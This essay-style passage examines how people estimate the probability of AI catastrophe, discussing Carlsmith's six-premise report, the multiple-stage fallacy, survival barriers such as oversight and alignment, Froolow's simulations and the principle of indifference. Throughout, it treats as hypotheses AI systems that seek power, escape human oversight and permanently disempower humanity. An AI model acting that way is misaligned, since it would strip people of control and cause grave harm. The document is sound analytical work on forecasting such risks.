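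In the same post he tests the strength of a belief by asking how indignant he would feel if it turned out to be false. One of his examples is waking up to find banks charging negative interest on loans. A commenter replied that banks had already done this, at least briefly, and linked to a newspaper report from December 2008.

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Yudkowsky that he was unsatisfied with a theory that made one extreme prediction, the death of humanity, and none about what would happen before it. Yudkowsky asked which theories had done better over the previous three years. He said that the future is mostly very hard to predict, but that its end state is easier to foresee than the path to it. He then used the lottery again to explain how a forecast that comes from ignorance can sound strangely confident.

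In his most extreme version of this, he said that people who claim to be very unsure about the future should perhaps expect every arrangement of the solar system's molecules to be equally probable. Hardly any of those arrangements contain humans, so these people would be nearly certain of human extinction. He added that things aren't really that bad, and that he was only illustrating how much depends on which possibilities a person is unsure over. Hardly any of the arrangements contain the Moon either, so anyone who had reasoned this way each evening would have wrongly predicted that the Moon would be gone by morning.

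Patel said this was not a reasonable starting point, and Yudkowsky proposed another, in which an AI is equally likely to pursue any goal it could compute. Patel answered that engineers know the data and the objective they use in training. Yudkowsky said humans turned out quite different from what evolution selected them for. By then they were discussing how AI training works and whether good values are a small target for it, and the lottery example can't settle either question.

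Patel also suggested presuming that things will go on as they are unless there are very good reasons to think otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that what people call normal is a brief moment in a universe 13.8 billion years old. Patel objected that a preacher could use the same argument to defend the Rapture, and Yudkowsky answered that the Rapture would violate the laws of physics. He then asked whether Patel believed that intelligent beings would eventually fill the world with things they had designed, instead of things that merely copy themselves. Patel did, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Patel's scepticism would rule this out as well. Patel called it a good point but said it left open how and when the change would happen. It also leaves open whether people would survive. Yudkowsky had shown that Patel couldn't dismiss a forecast merely for being strange, but a strange forecast still needs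 evidence.

Other critics have repeated Patel's complaint that intermediate predictions are missing. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will appear in the sky before then, and people who foresaw millions of covid infections after five months also had expectations for the second month. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that some processes are predictable only at the end. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists know this because they have watched many such atoms decay. Yudkowsky told Patel that aliens who had seen 10,000 planets build AI could predict fairly well how it would turn out, but that people on Earth are guessing much more blindly.

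### The objection that default failure needs a model

The commenter who told Langosco that nobody can expect failure by default without a model was thinking of a model in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal. The commenter said this was exactly what Bob disputes. The commenter could almost accept an even split as a forecast made without a model, but wasn't sure. The lottery player's mistake shows that an even split isn't neutral, because it depends on having divided the future into two parts.

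A second complaint was that Langosco had used ordinary accidents as a guide to catastrophes that could end humanity. If first attempts at rockets and programs were a good comparison, they would justify a very high estimate, but Bob doubts that the comparison is good. Alice might answer that Bob is also making a comparison, with inventions that did not kill everyone.

Langosco conceded most of this. He said he had never meant to call AI safety default-failure without a model, and wasn't sure what a prediction without a model would be. He also agreed that his post alone should not convince a sceptic that catastrophe is likely, because the case for treating AI as default-failure needs arguments about AI that he had left out. But he maintained that Bob can't call Alice overconfident without saying which part of her reasoning he doubts.

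Another commenter did name some parts. Advanced AI might not pursue goals consistently over time, and systems built from language models, which reason in ordinary words, might be easy to inspect and correct. The commenter also asked whether people would get successive chances to make a system safe. Langosco says that repeated testing is how software moves from default-failure to default-success, so this question matters a great deal for his distinction. Quirk's review quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's answer that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work "on the first try" on one that is strong enough. The commenter's hope therefore depends on whether what engineers learn from the weaker systems still holds for the stronger one.

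## The view that complication counts against every detailed forecast

The case for an AI catastrophe can also be long and complicated, and some people count that against it. Logan Zoellner, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 to 20%, ignores long lists of reasons for pessimism. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, he says that a longer argument is more likely to contain a mistake because more details have to be true. The same reasoning applies equally to hopeful stories, such as the earlier one about a treaty.

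Commenters replied that an argument's length doesn't measure how unlikely its conclusion is. Some sentences explain terms to newcomers, and others add detail that the conclusion doesn't depend on. Leaving a premise unstated also doesn't make the conclusion more likely. One commenter agreed that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but said the same of the arguments for survival. To judge how much complication lowers a forecast's probability, a reader needs a list of the things that must all be true and a probability for each.

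### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith supplied both for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers a catastrophe in which AI systems that people have lost control of permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He breaks it into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

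| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
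| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doesn't consider any of the six premises very unlikely, yet the result is about 5%. He says readers should treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Raising the two 40% figures to 56% would be enough to bring the result above 10%. A reader who is certain that people will build such systems by 2070 can replace the first figure with 100% and get 7.9%.

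He also has a doubt about the argument as a whole, because it feels like "a very specific way things could go". He thinks people can make some specific forecasts, such as that the economy will grow or the climate will get hotter. But he has a sense that visions like this one usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He adds that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

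Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises already lowers the forecast for requiring all of them, so lowering it again because the story is specific risks double counting. Carlsmith's doubt makes sense if it is about mistakes that affect the whole picture, which is the model uncertainty discussed earlier. But unforeseen events could also cause a catastrophe by a route his premises leave out. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He therefore calls his result a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two.

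### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, used a similar method in August 2015 to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, he listed six stages that Trump would have to get through: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver's figure was 2%. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he wrote that parties want reliable, electable nominees. He thought Trump did so badly on both counts that he expected the party to go to extraordinary lengths to stop him.

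By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this as an example of a general error, which is to split an event into stages, give each a probability and multiply them to get a small number. He mainly objects that people don't allow for how much they would learn from seeing the earlier stages succeed. He suspects Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already won several contests.

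Suppose there was a 10% chance that the party couldn't stop Trump, in which case he would pass each stage with 90% probability. Otherwise he would pass each stage with about 46% probability. His chance of passing each stage, considered on its own, is then 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 6.1%, about four times the chance of getting six heads in six coin flips. Once Trump has passed four, his chance of passing the other two is 59%, because his success is good evidence that the party can't stop him.

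On these numbers, a forecaster could have thought in August that Trump was very unlikely to win, and by the end of March that he was more likely than not to win. Yudkowsky agrees that a low estimate might not have been crazy at the start, but he objects to how Silver reached it. A single nomination can't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with that probability sometimes happen. Silver did later write, however, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* says Trump became recognisable as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016.

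The market figure was less steady than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. On 1 April, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Has to Win on First Ballot* (2016), Silver reported that the betting exchange Betfair had Trump at 56%, down from about 70% but still more than twice 25%. Bettors also put the chance that the party's convention would need more than one ballot at 63%, and Silver said the two figures didn't make much sense together. If only Trump could win on the first ballot, they imply a 37% chance that he would do so and about a 30% chance that he would win if the convention went further (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.30 ≈ 0.56).

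This sum adds the probabilities of two routes to the nomination, whereas a list of stages would multiply them. Trump could collect enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, or he could fall short and win the fight. Leaving out alternative routes is another mistake on Yudkowsky's list, though he didn't think it had mattered much in Silver's case. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won so many delegates that the endgame never took place.

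Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Suppose an event consists of ten steps, each with a 99% chance given the ones before, so that the whole event has about a 90% chance of happening. Someone who thinks it arrogant to go above 90% for any step will give the whole event a chance of about 35% at most. A sceptic can make the event look even less likely by listing more steps.

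Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and recommends that nobody do so. That goes too far, because multiplying is correct as long as each stage's probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Some commenters complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes splitting an event into stages sound like a mistake in itself. One who had worked on the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely split events into stages.

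They also disagreed about Yudkowsky's worst example, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he describes Yudkowsky's list of mistakes as a way to "screw up predictive modeling", but doesn't accept that he made them. One reader supported Yudkowsky, arguing that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that everything up to and including the freezing would go well. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would make somebody more likely to develop a way to revive people. Another reader couldn't find any obvious errors of the kind Yudkowsky described. It is hard to adjust thirty probabilities for everything that earlier successes would reveal, and hard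 for an outsider to tell whether someone has done so.

The same criticism applies to Carlsmith's report. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* cites a review of it by Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, to argue that a model with so many requirements for catastrophe is biased towards low answers. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the same claim about estimating the chance of an AI takeover in stages, and states 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct.

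Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warned that he might be treating the premises as less connected than they are, and that adding premises tends to lower the answer. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that anyone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly may overlook how many things it requires. So even if splitting a forecast into premises biases the answer, that doesn't show that estimating it directly is better.

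### Counting the ways to escape

Carlsmith also rewrites the argument with survival as the outcome. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of his six premises is false. There is a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems, a 13% chance that people can but have no strong incentive to, and a 31.2% chance that they have the incentive but safe systems aren't much harder to build. Failures of the remaining three premises add 7.3%, 8.1% and 0.3%. These add up to 94.9%, which leaves his 5.1% chance of catastrophe.

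The same beliefs make catastrophe conjunctive, because it needs all six premises to be true, and survival disjunctive, because it needs only one to be false. A listener therefore learns little from hearing a risk called "conjunctive" until they know which outcome the speaker has broken into steps and why every step is necessary.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the ways to escape in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025), a commentary on their paper, sets out the four barriers in their model:

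- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one barrier is enough to prevent destruction if it holds. To get the probability of destruction, the philosophers multiply the chances that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. Although the paper is about survival, its calculation is the same kind as Carlsmith's, with four steps instead of six.

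Another forecaster might think survival has four requirements. Researchers must find a way to make powerful AI safe, every leading company must use it, it must keep working as the systems improve, and nobody may steal a system and remove the protection. If each requirement has a 50% chance of being met once the earlier ones are met, the probability of survival is 6.25% and the probability of catastrophe is 93.75%. Both forecasters use four probabilities of 50%, but they disagree about whether one success is enough or all four are necessary. A 50% figure that only expresses uncertainty can't settle that. Langosco's comparison with software bugs treats AI as a case where every success is necessary.

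*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how people can also misjudge a list of alternatives. If there are twenty independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance of disaster is 18%. Someone who gives each route 5%, because they are unwilling to go lower, will put it at 64%.

### Barriers that depend on one another

Grossi thinks 6.25% is too low, even for someone who knows nothing about the four barriers, because the barriers are connected. He adapts the philosophers' example of a person stranded on an island who hopes that one of two companies will send a boat. If each has an independent 50% chance of sending one, there is a 25% chance that neither will. But suppose the second company would learn about the stranded person either from the first company's boat or from a distress signal. Then the second company is less likely to send a boat if the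 first doesn't. If its chance falls to, say, 25%, the chance that nobody comes rises to 37.5%.

Grossi says that oversight depends on alignment in a similar way, because people will probably need AI to control AI. He divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats them as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so oversight's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. The chance of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%, or 1.5 times the original figure. He also adds a third kind of oversight, which relies on a ban on research. With two of the three kinds unavailable, oversight's chance of success falls to about 17%, and the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

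This is a good reason to look for connections between the barriers, but the new numbers are no better supported than the old ones. The original 50% for oversight was already supposed to assume that alignment had failed. Someone who took this into account and still chose 50% has no reason to lower it. Grossi is addressing people who chose 50% out of ignorance, and they would arrive at a different probability if he divided oversight differently. He acknowledges that this use of the principle of indifference is controversial.

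His own discussion shows how much the estimate depends on how the barriers are divided. The philosophers suggest adding a fifth barrier for survival stories that nobody has thought of. If it also has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction falls to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction falls to 0.39%. The estimate can therefore drop from 10.4% to 0.39%, a factor of almost 27, without any new information about AI. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning a probability to the unknown stories, and probably none for assigning a single probability to destruction either.

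He also describes how trying to raise one barrier could weaken another. He suggests that after nuclear accidents, research lost its funding and safer reactors arrived more slowly, so people kept using older, less safe ones. An AI accident might similarly lead governments to cut research. If a powerful system emerged anyway, largely by improving itself, the methods for controlling it would be out of date. A forecaster who estimates the chances of a successful ban and of successful oversight separately would miss this connection.

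In both Silver's example and Grossi's, the outcome requires every step to go one way, and a connection between the steps makes that more likely. Trump needed to win at every stage, and destruction needs every barrier to fail. Connections also make survival more likely when it requires several things to go right, just as the program was more likely to be free of bugs because the suspected ones might all come from one misreading. A forecaster who ignores such connections will underestimate the probability of whichever outcome needs everything to go one way.

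### Uncertainty about every step

A health economist who posts as Froolow argues that the usual estimates of AI risk are too high because forecasters overlook their uncertainty about each step. Froolow entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk from AGI at about 15% if somebody builds it. Froolow asked 42 people for probabilities like Carlsmith's, assuming somebody invents AGI. The average answers to the six questions ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe.

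Froolow then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. Scott Alexander explains their idea by imagining that God tosses a coin and makes ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would be no surprise. For AI, Froolow had a computer pick one survey answer at random for each of six questions and multiply the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of these simulated worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6%.

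Low-risk worlds are common because a single low answer makes the whole risk small, however high the other answers are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%. Froolow is right about this, and also right that an average can hide large differences in risk between worlds.

But it doesn't follow that the probability of catastrophe is low. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other's. That gives four equally likely worlds, with risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median risk is 9%, and three of the four worlds have a risk no higher than that. But by the rule of total probability, the chance of disaster is the mean of the four risks, which is 25%.

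A forecaster who ignored the uncertainty and gave each step a 50% chance would also have said 25%. When the steps' probabilities are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Uncertainty about the steps widens the range of possible risks and lowers the median, but it doesn't change the probability of the disaster.

In Froolow's simulations, the median risk was a little under 3% and the mean, according to the forum discussion, was 9.65%. The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each risk to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the root that matches the number of risks, and converting the result back to a probability. One commenter noticed that worlds with a risk above 35% made up 7.6% of the simulations. Those worlds contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the probability of catastrophe, so on Froolow's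 results the total can't be 1.6%.

Another commenter described a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, when your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so accepting the bet gains you $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of odds instead, you would estimate your chance at about 9% and wrongly turn the bet down.

Froolow answered that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from different people, and several commenters agreed. But combining opinions is a different task from working out what a single set of beliefs implies. Someone could use the method to get one probability for each step and then multiply those probabilities. One commenter said the average answers in Froolow's table were geometric means of odds. If so, Froolow had already done this and got 18.7%.

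The simulations also combined answers from different people. Suppose half the respondents say 90% to both of two questions and the other half say 10% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives a total risk of 81% for the first group and 1% for the second, with a mean of 41%. If a computer picks the two answers from different people at random, the mean falls to 25%, because many of the combinations pair a pessimist's answer with an optimist's. Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are connected. When asked directly for the total risk, survey respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

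The choice of Carlsmith's model also mattered. A commenter predicted that the same survey, built on a list of alternative routes to catastrophe, would give a much higher risk and be just as unreliable. Soares had argued for viewing the risk this way. Froolow replied that Soares had provided no numerical model to use, and that Carlsmith's was the only suitable one in the literature.

Froolow's best defence was that the spread of risks matters for deciding what to do. Suppose you buy a house in a neighbourhood where the average chance of a fire is 10% a year, and a builder tells you that the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for the rest. You would want to find out who wired yours, because you should sell or rewire one of Smith's houses and could save money on insurance for any other. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses,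 so the median risk is 1%. But until you find out who wired your house, the chance that it will catch fire this year is still 10%, and an insurer who charged every owner for a 1% risk would soon go bankrupt.

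## Whether ignorance yields a probability at all

Carlsmith and Froolow started with probabilities people already held and worked out what followed. The woman and the man in the opening conversation disagree at an earlier step, about what probability is left once they set the detailed model aside. Either may claim to have reached a figure without assuming anything.

### The principle of indifference

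The traditional way to derive a probability from ignorance is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal weight. The lottery player misapplied it when he called his odds fifty-fifty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Laplace reduced every problem of chance to a number of "equally possible cases" and defined an event's probability as the share of those cases in which it happens. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who criticized the principle, later named it.

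The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the rule is circular. If "equally possible" only means "equally probable", Laplace assumed what he set out to explain. Keynes avoids the phrase by asking whether there is any known reason to favour one case over another. But people hardly ever lack evidence. Even with a coin, they have seen other coins tossed and know a little physics. If they say the evidence is evenly balanced, they have already weighed it, and the weighing seems to need probabilities. Likewise, someone who says the arguments for and against human survival cancel out has made a judgement about them and has to defend it.

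The rule also gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. If the only options are a good future and a bad one, the good future has a probability of one half. If people may flourish, survive in misery or die out, it has a probability of one third. If one counts every arrangement of matter separately, as Yudkowsky did for the sake of argument in his interview with Patel, its probability is close to zero. These answers contradict each other, and the rule provides no way to choose between the divisions.

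A gambler has a reason to divide the roll of a fair die into six outcomes rather than into "six" and "not six". Secretly renumbering the faces wouldn't change the gambler's situation, so the gambler has no grounds for treating one face differently from another. "Good future" and "bad future" aren't interchangeable like this, because people know different things about what each would require. Dividing the possible futures as finely as possible, into individual arrangements of matter, doesn't help either, because physical processes don't make every arrangement equally likely.

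### The cube factory

When a quantity can vary continuously, there may be no natural list of cases. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes of different sizes, up to some maximum. A customer who knows nothing else wants the probability that the next cube's side will be at most half the maximum length. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with half the side has a quarter of the face area and an eighth of the volume, so the answer to the same question is 1/4 if every area is equally likely and 1/8 if every volume is equally likely.

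The same thing happens with forecasts of when something will arrive. If a research project will take between 10 and 100 years, and every duration is equally likely, the chance that it will finish within 20 years is 11%. But the project could also be described as completing between 1% and 10% of the work each year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is 56%. A forecaster who gives equal weight to equal multiples, so that 10 to 20 years is as likely as 50 to 100, gets 30%.

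The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that a careful statement of what a person doesn't know could often settle which weighting to use. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) starts from the requirement that someone who has the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. Jaynes imagines two observers whose watches run at different speeds. They want to estimate the rate of a random process without any idea of its time scale. Since they know equally little, their starting probabilities must have the same form, even though they measure in different units. Only one weighting meets this condition, and it gives equal weight to ranges that span the same multiple, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100.

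This method can make some cube problems consistent. If the sides range from one eighth of the maximum to the maximum, giving equal weight to equal multiples means a side has a 2/3 probability of being at most half the maximum, whether the customer works with lengths, areas or volumes. But the customer needs a reason to use that weighting. Jaynes's observers have one because changing the unit doesn't change their problem, whereas a customer who knows the largest and smallest sizes already knows something about the scale.

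Jaynes also shows that people can mean different things by ignorance. Suppose a chemist finds an unlabelled jar, and the first sample from it dissolves in water. Laplace would have started by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. Any real chemist would be much surer. Jaynes's alternative puts most of the weight near 0 and 1, so one success is strong evidence that every sample will dissolve. He says Laplace's choice suits someone who already knows that both results are physically possible, and his own suits someone who doesn't. Jaynes concludes that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to give definite starting probabilities.

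To use his method on the future of AI, a forecaster would have to name changes to the problem that leave everything they know unchanged, and it is hard to think of any. Reversing the order of the coming years would clearly change the forecaster's situation. Changing the time scale would too, because forecasters know how long people live, how quickly companies build computers and how long earlier research took.

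### Entropy and the base measure

People who want to sound more technical about humility sometimes say that an uncertain person should choose the forecast with the greatest entropy. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out set that fits the known facts. But "spread out" needs something to be spread out over. The base measure is the weighting of possibilities that counts as perfectly even, and entropy relative to it is

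H = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of possibility i, mᵢ is its weight in the base measure, and Σ means that the terms are added together. If the weights sum to 1 and the forecast matches them exactly, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and H is 0, its highest possible value. Any other forecast has a negative H. The more familiar formula for entropy leaves out m because it gives every item on the list equal weight.

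In this example, one person's base measure gives equal weight to a good future and a bad one. The other person's gives equal weight to four kinds of future, one good and three bad. The entropies are in bits.

| Forecast | Entropy relative to the 50:50 base | Entropy relative to the 25:75 base |
|---|---|---|
| 50% good, 50% bad | 0 | −0.21 |
| 25% good, 75% bad | −0.19 | 0 |

Each forecaster can calculate that the other's forecast has less entropy and call the other overconfident. Both calculations are correct, but they measure only how far each forecast is from the weighting chosen at the start.

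Jaynes made the same point about continuous quantities. If a person knows only a quantity's range, the maximum-entropy distribution is the base measure, scaled so that the total probability is 1. The principle can't supply the base measure, but it helps when somebody has good grounds for one and then learns a further fact, such as an average, because it shows how to take account of that fact while assuming as little else as possible.

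Even with a sound base measure, the answer can be wrong. Jaynes describes how physicists around 1900 in effect used this method to predict how much heat different substances would absorb, and got wrong answers. They had spread the probability over every energy that classical physics allows, but atoms can have only certain energies. The failed predictions were among the first clues that led to quantum theory. The physicists had reasoned sensibly from what they knew, and they learned they were missing something because they could measure the heat. Nobody can run a civilisation's future repeatedly to check a weighting this way.

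### Humbali

Yudkowsky mocked a careless appeal to entropy in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue about forecasting when AGI will be built. In it he mainly criticizes a 2020 report, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, that estimated the necessary computing power by comparison with the brain and put the median arrival date at 2050. A character named Eliezer expects AGI sooner, and another, Humbali, tells him that his forecast has lower entropy because it puts more probability on each of the coming years. Humbali says that, to the extent that Eliezer might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy, and therefore towards a later date.

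Eliezer asks about a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now. Someone might reach it by noting that humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and guessing that it will take about as long again. Humbali agrees that this forecast has even more entropy, and says it is too unconfident even for him. But it also implies about a 99% probability that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits that he would call anyone who gave that probability overconfident.

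Humbali first uses a base measure that gives every year equal weight. When that leads to a conclusion he doesn't like, he replaces it with his own forecast, which is spread over the next century with a median of 30 years, and declares this forecast "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be". By that standard, nobody could be less confident than he is.

The first base measure wouldn't have worked anyway, because no forecast has the most entropy. The future has no last year, so a forecaster can always increase the entropy by spreading the probability over more years. Setting a limit of a million years would solve this, but the maximum-entropy forecast would then give AGI only a 0.01% chance of arriving in the next century. If the forecaster measures width in multiples instead of years, "between 3 and 30 years" is as wide as "between 10 and 100 years", and choosing the later forecast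 shows no more humility. Yudkowsky's own example of an AI that improves itself within a week depended on a similar choice between years and powers of ten.

Humbali finally says that Eliezer should move at least partway towards what other people think. Eliezer asks whether that includes the person in the street, and Humbali answers that he means himself and the people he spends time with. A better version of this advice is that disagreement from well-informed people can be a good reason to move, because they may know something the forecaster doesn't. But this relies on evidence about what those people know, and it might move the forecast earlier or later. Eliezer says he makes one such correction himself, and expects AGI somewhat later than his first guess because events have usually taken longer than he expected.

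Yudkowsky invented Humbali, and he says explicitly in the dialogue that Open Philanthropy never argued like him. Yudkowsky had met one person who seemed puzzled that he did not shift his views towards the organisation's. So refuting Humbali does not discredit the 2050 date, which Yudkowsky attacks on other grounds.

### From ignorance to near-certain doom

Pessimists can make Humbali's mistake too. An unfinished public draft, *AGI: The Depth of Our Uncertainty*, says it will show why "our ignorance about AGI implies near-certain doom", given the balance of effort between making AI more capable and making it safe. It starts with entropy in physics. Someone who knows that the molecules in a heat source are mostly vibrating along one line can build an engine that gets more work out of it than an ordinary heat engine could. Someone who hasn't noticed the vibration can't, though a thermometer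 would show them both the same temperature. So what a person can do with a physical system depends partly on what they know about it.

The draft next says that anything that steers the world towards a goal has three parts: one that models its surroundings, one that uses the model to extract work, and one that directs the work. It discusses a gas heater and then ends with a list of empty headings, without supplying the step from entropy to doom.

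The physics could support a weaker conclusion, that people who don't understand an AI will find it hard to steer it towards an exactly specified result. But the engineer who overlooks the vibration only loses some useful work, and that ignorance doesn't make the gas do anything. To conclude that death is nearly certain, the draft would need to show that nearly all the outcomes an unsteered AI might reach are lethal, and that it is likely to reach one of those. That requires a weighting of possible AIs or possible futures, as does any argument that counts the goals an AI might have. Physicists have tested their base measure against a century of experiments, but the draft doesn't offer one for AGI.

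The draft also takes for granted that work on capability is far ahead of work on safety, so it does not argue from total ignorance. If capability work is that far ahead, there is reason for concern, and a pessimist would do better to argue from that than from ignorance.

### Declining to give a single number

If no weighting is better than the others, perhaps people should not choose one. Some philosophers and forecasters instead represent belief by a range of probabilities or a set of probability distributions, an approach called imprecise probability. They still think some forecasts are better than others. They argue that an intuition should be stated only as precisely as the process that produced it allows, and that people who guess about superintelligence have had little feedback on such guesses. So the range should widen as the event becomes less like anything that has happened before.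 Critics complain that someone who gives only a range may be unwilling to state even a median.

If the two speakers from the opening, who place 70% trust in the 1% model, think any fallback probability between 0.1% and 50% is defensible, their forecast runs from 0.73% to 15.7%. The woman's 15% and the man's 0.8% are both within that range, but neither speaker may present one end of it as the whole forecast.

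They still had to choose the limits of 0.1% and 50%. If they allowed every fallback from 0 to 1, the forecast would run from 0.7% to 30.7%. If they had no model either, and started from every probability between 0 and 1, ordinary evidence would never narrow the range, because however much they gathered, some starting probabilities would be so extreme that it barely changed them. A forecaster who gives a range has to defend less than one who gives a single figure, but still has to rule out some weightings.

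A related idea comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Grossi's conclusion that there is probably no sensible basis for a single probability of destruction by AI belongs to this tradition. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* uses "Knightian uncertainty" more loosely, to mean flaws or gaps in a person's model that they can't account for directly. For example, someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still report a 10%, 20% or 30% chance that they will.

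The post gives some good reasons for leaving room for the unknown. A question may be ambiguous, for example if someone in 1923 asks whether humans will be extinct in a thousand years without saying whether people who have merged with machines count as human. Or nobody may be able to conceive of the answer. Someone in 1823 wondering whether physics would be the fastest-moving science two centuries later couldn't have thought of computer science.

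Ideally, according to the post, a forecaster would report three figures, for "true", "false" and Knightian uncertainty. In practice, people often add the third to "false" and treat "true" as the claim that has the burden of proof. The post itself calls this "pretty unprincipled". In its example, the unexplained 20% goes to cooperation with aliens because the post puts the burden of proof on whoever says that cooperation won't happen. If the burden were on whoever says it will, the same uncertainty would leave the chance of cooperation near zero. Assigning the burden of proof therefore has the same effect as choosing a fallback, but is easier to overlook.

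The post recommends talking about the model first. A pessimist who says "I see vanishingly few plausible paths to survival" tells listeners what the model implies, and they can allow for its flaws themselves. If the pessimist says "90%" instead, the rest of the conversation may be an argument about whether anybody can predict the future that well.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates of AI risk

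The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to disregard numerical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't infer from these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but there is no comparable theory of AI.

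That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among forecasters with good track records was 0.38%, and the two groups still disagreed after months of trying to persuade each other.

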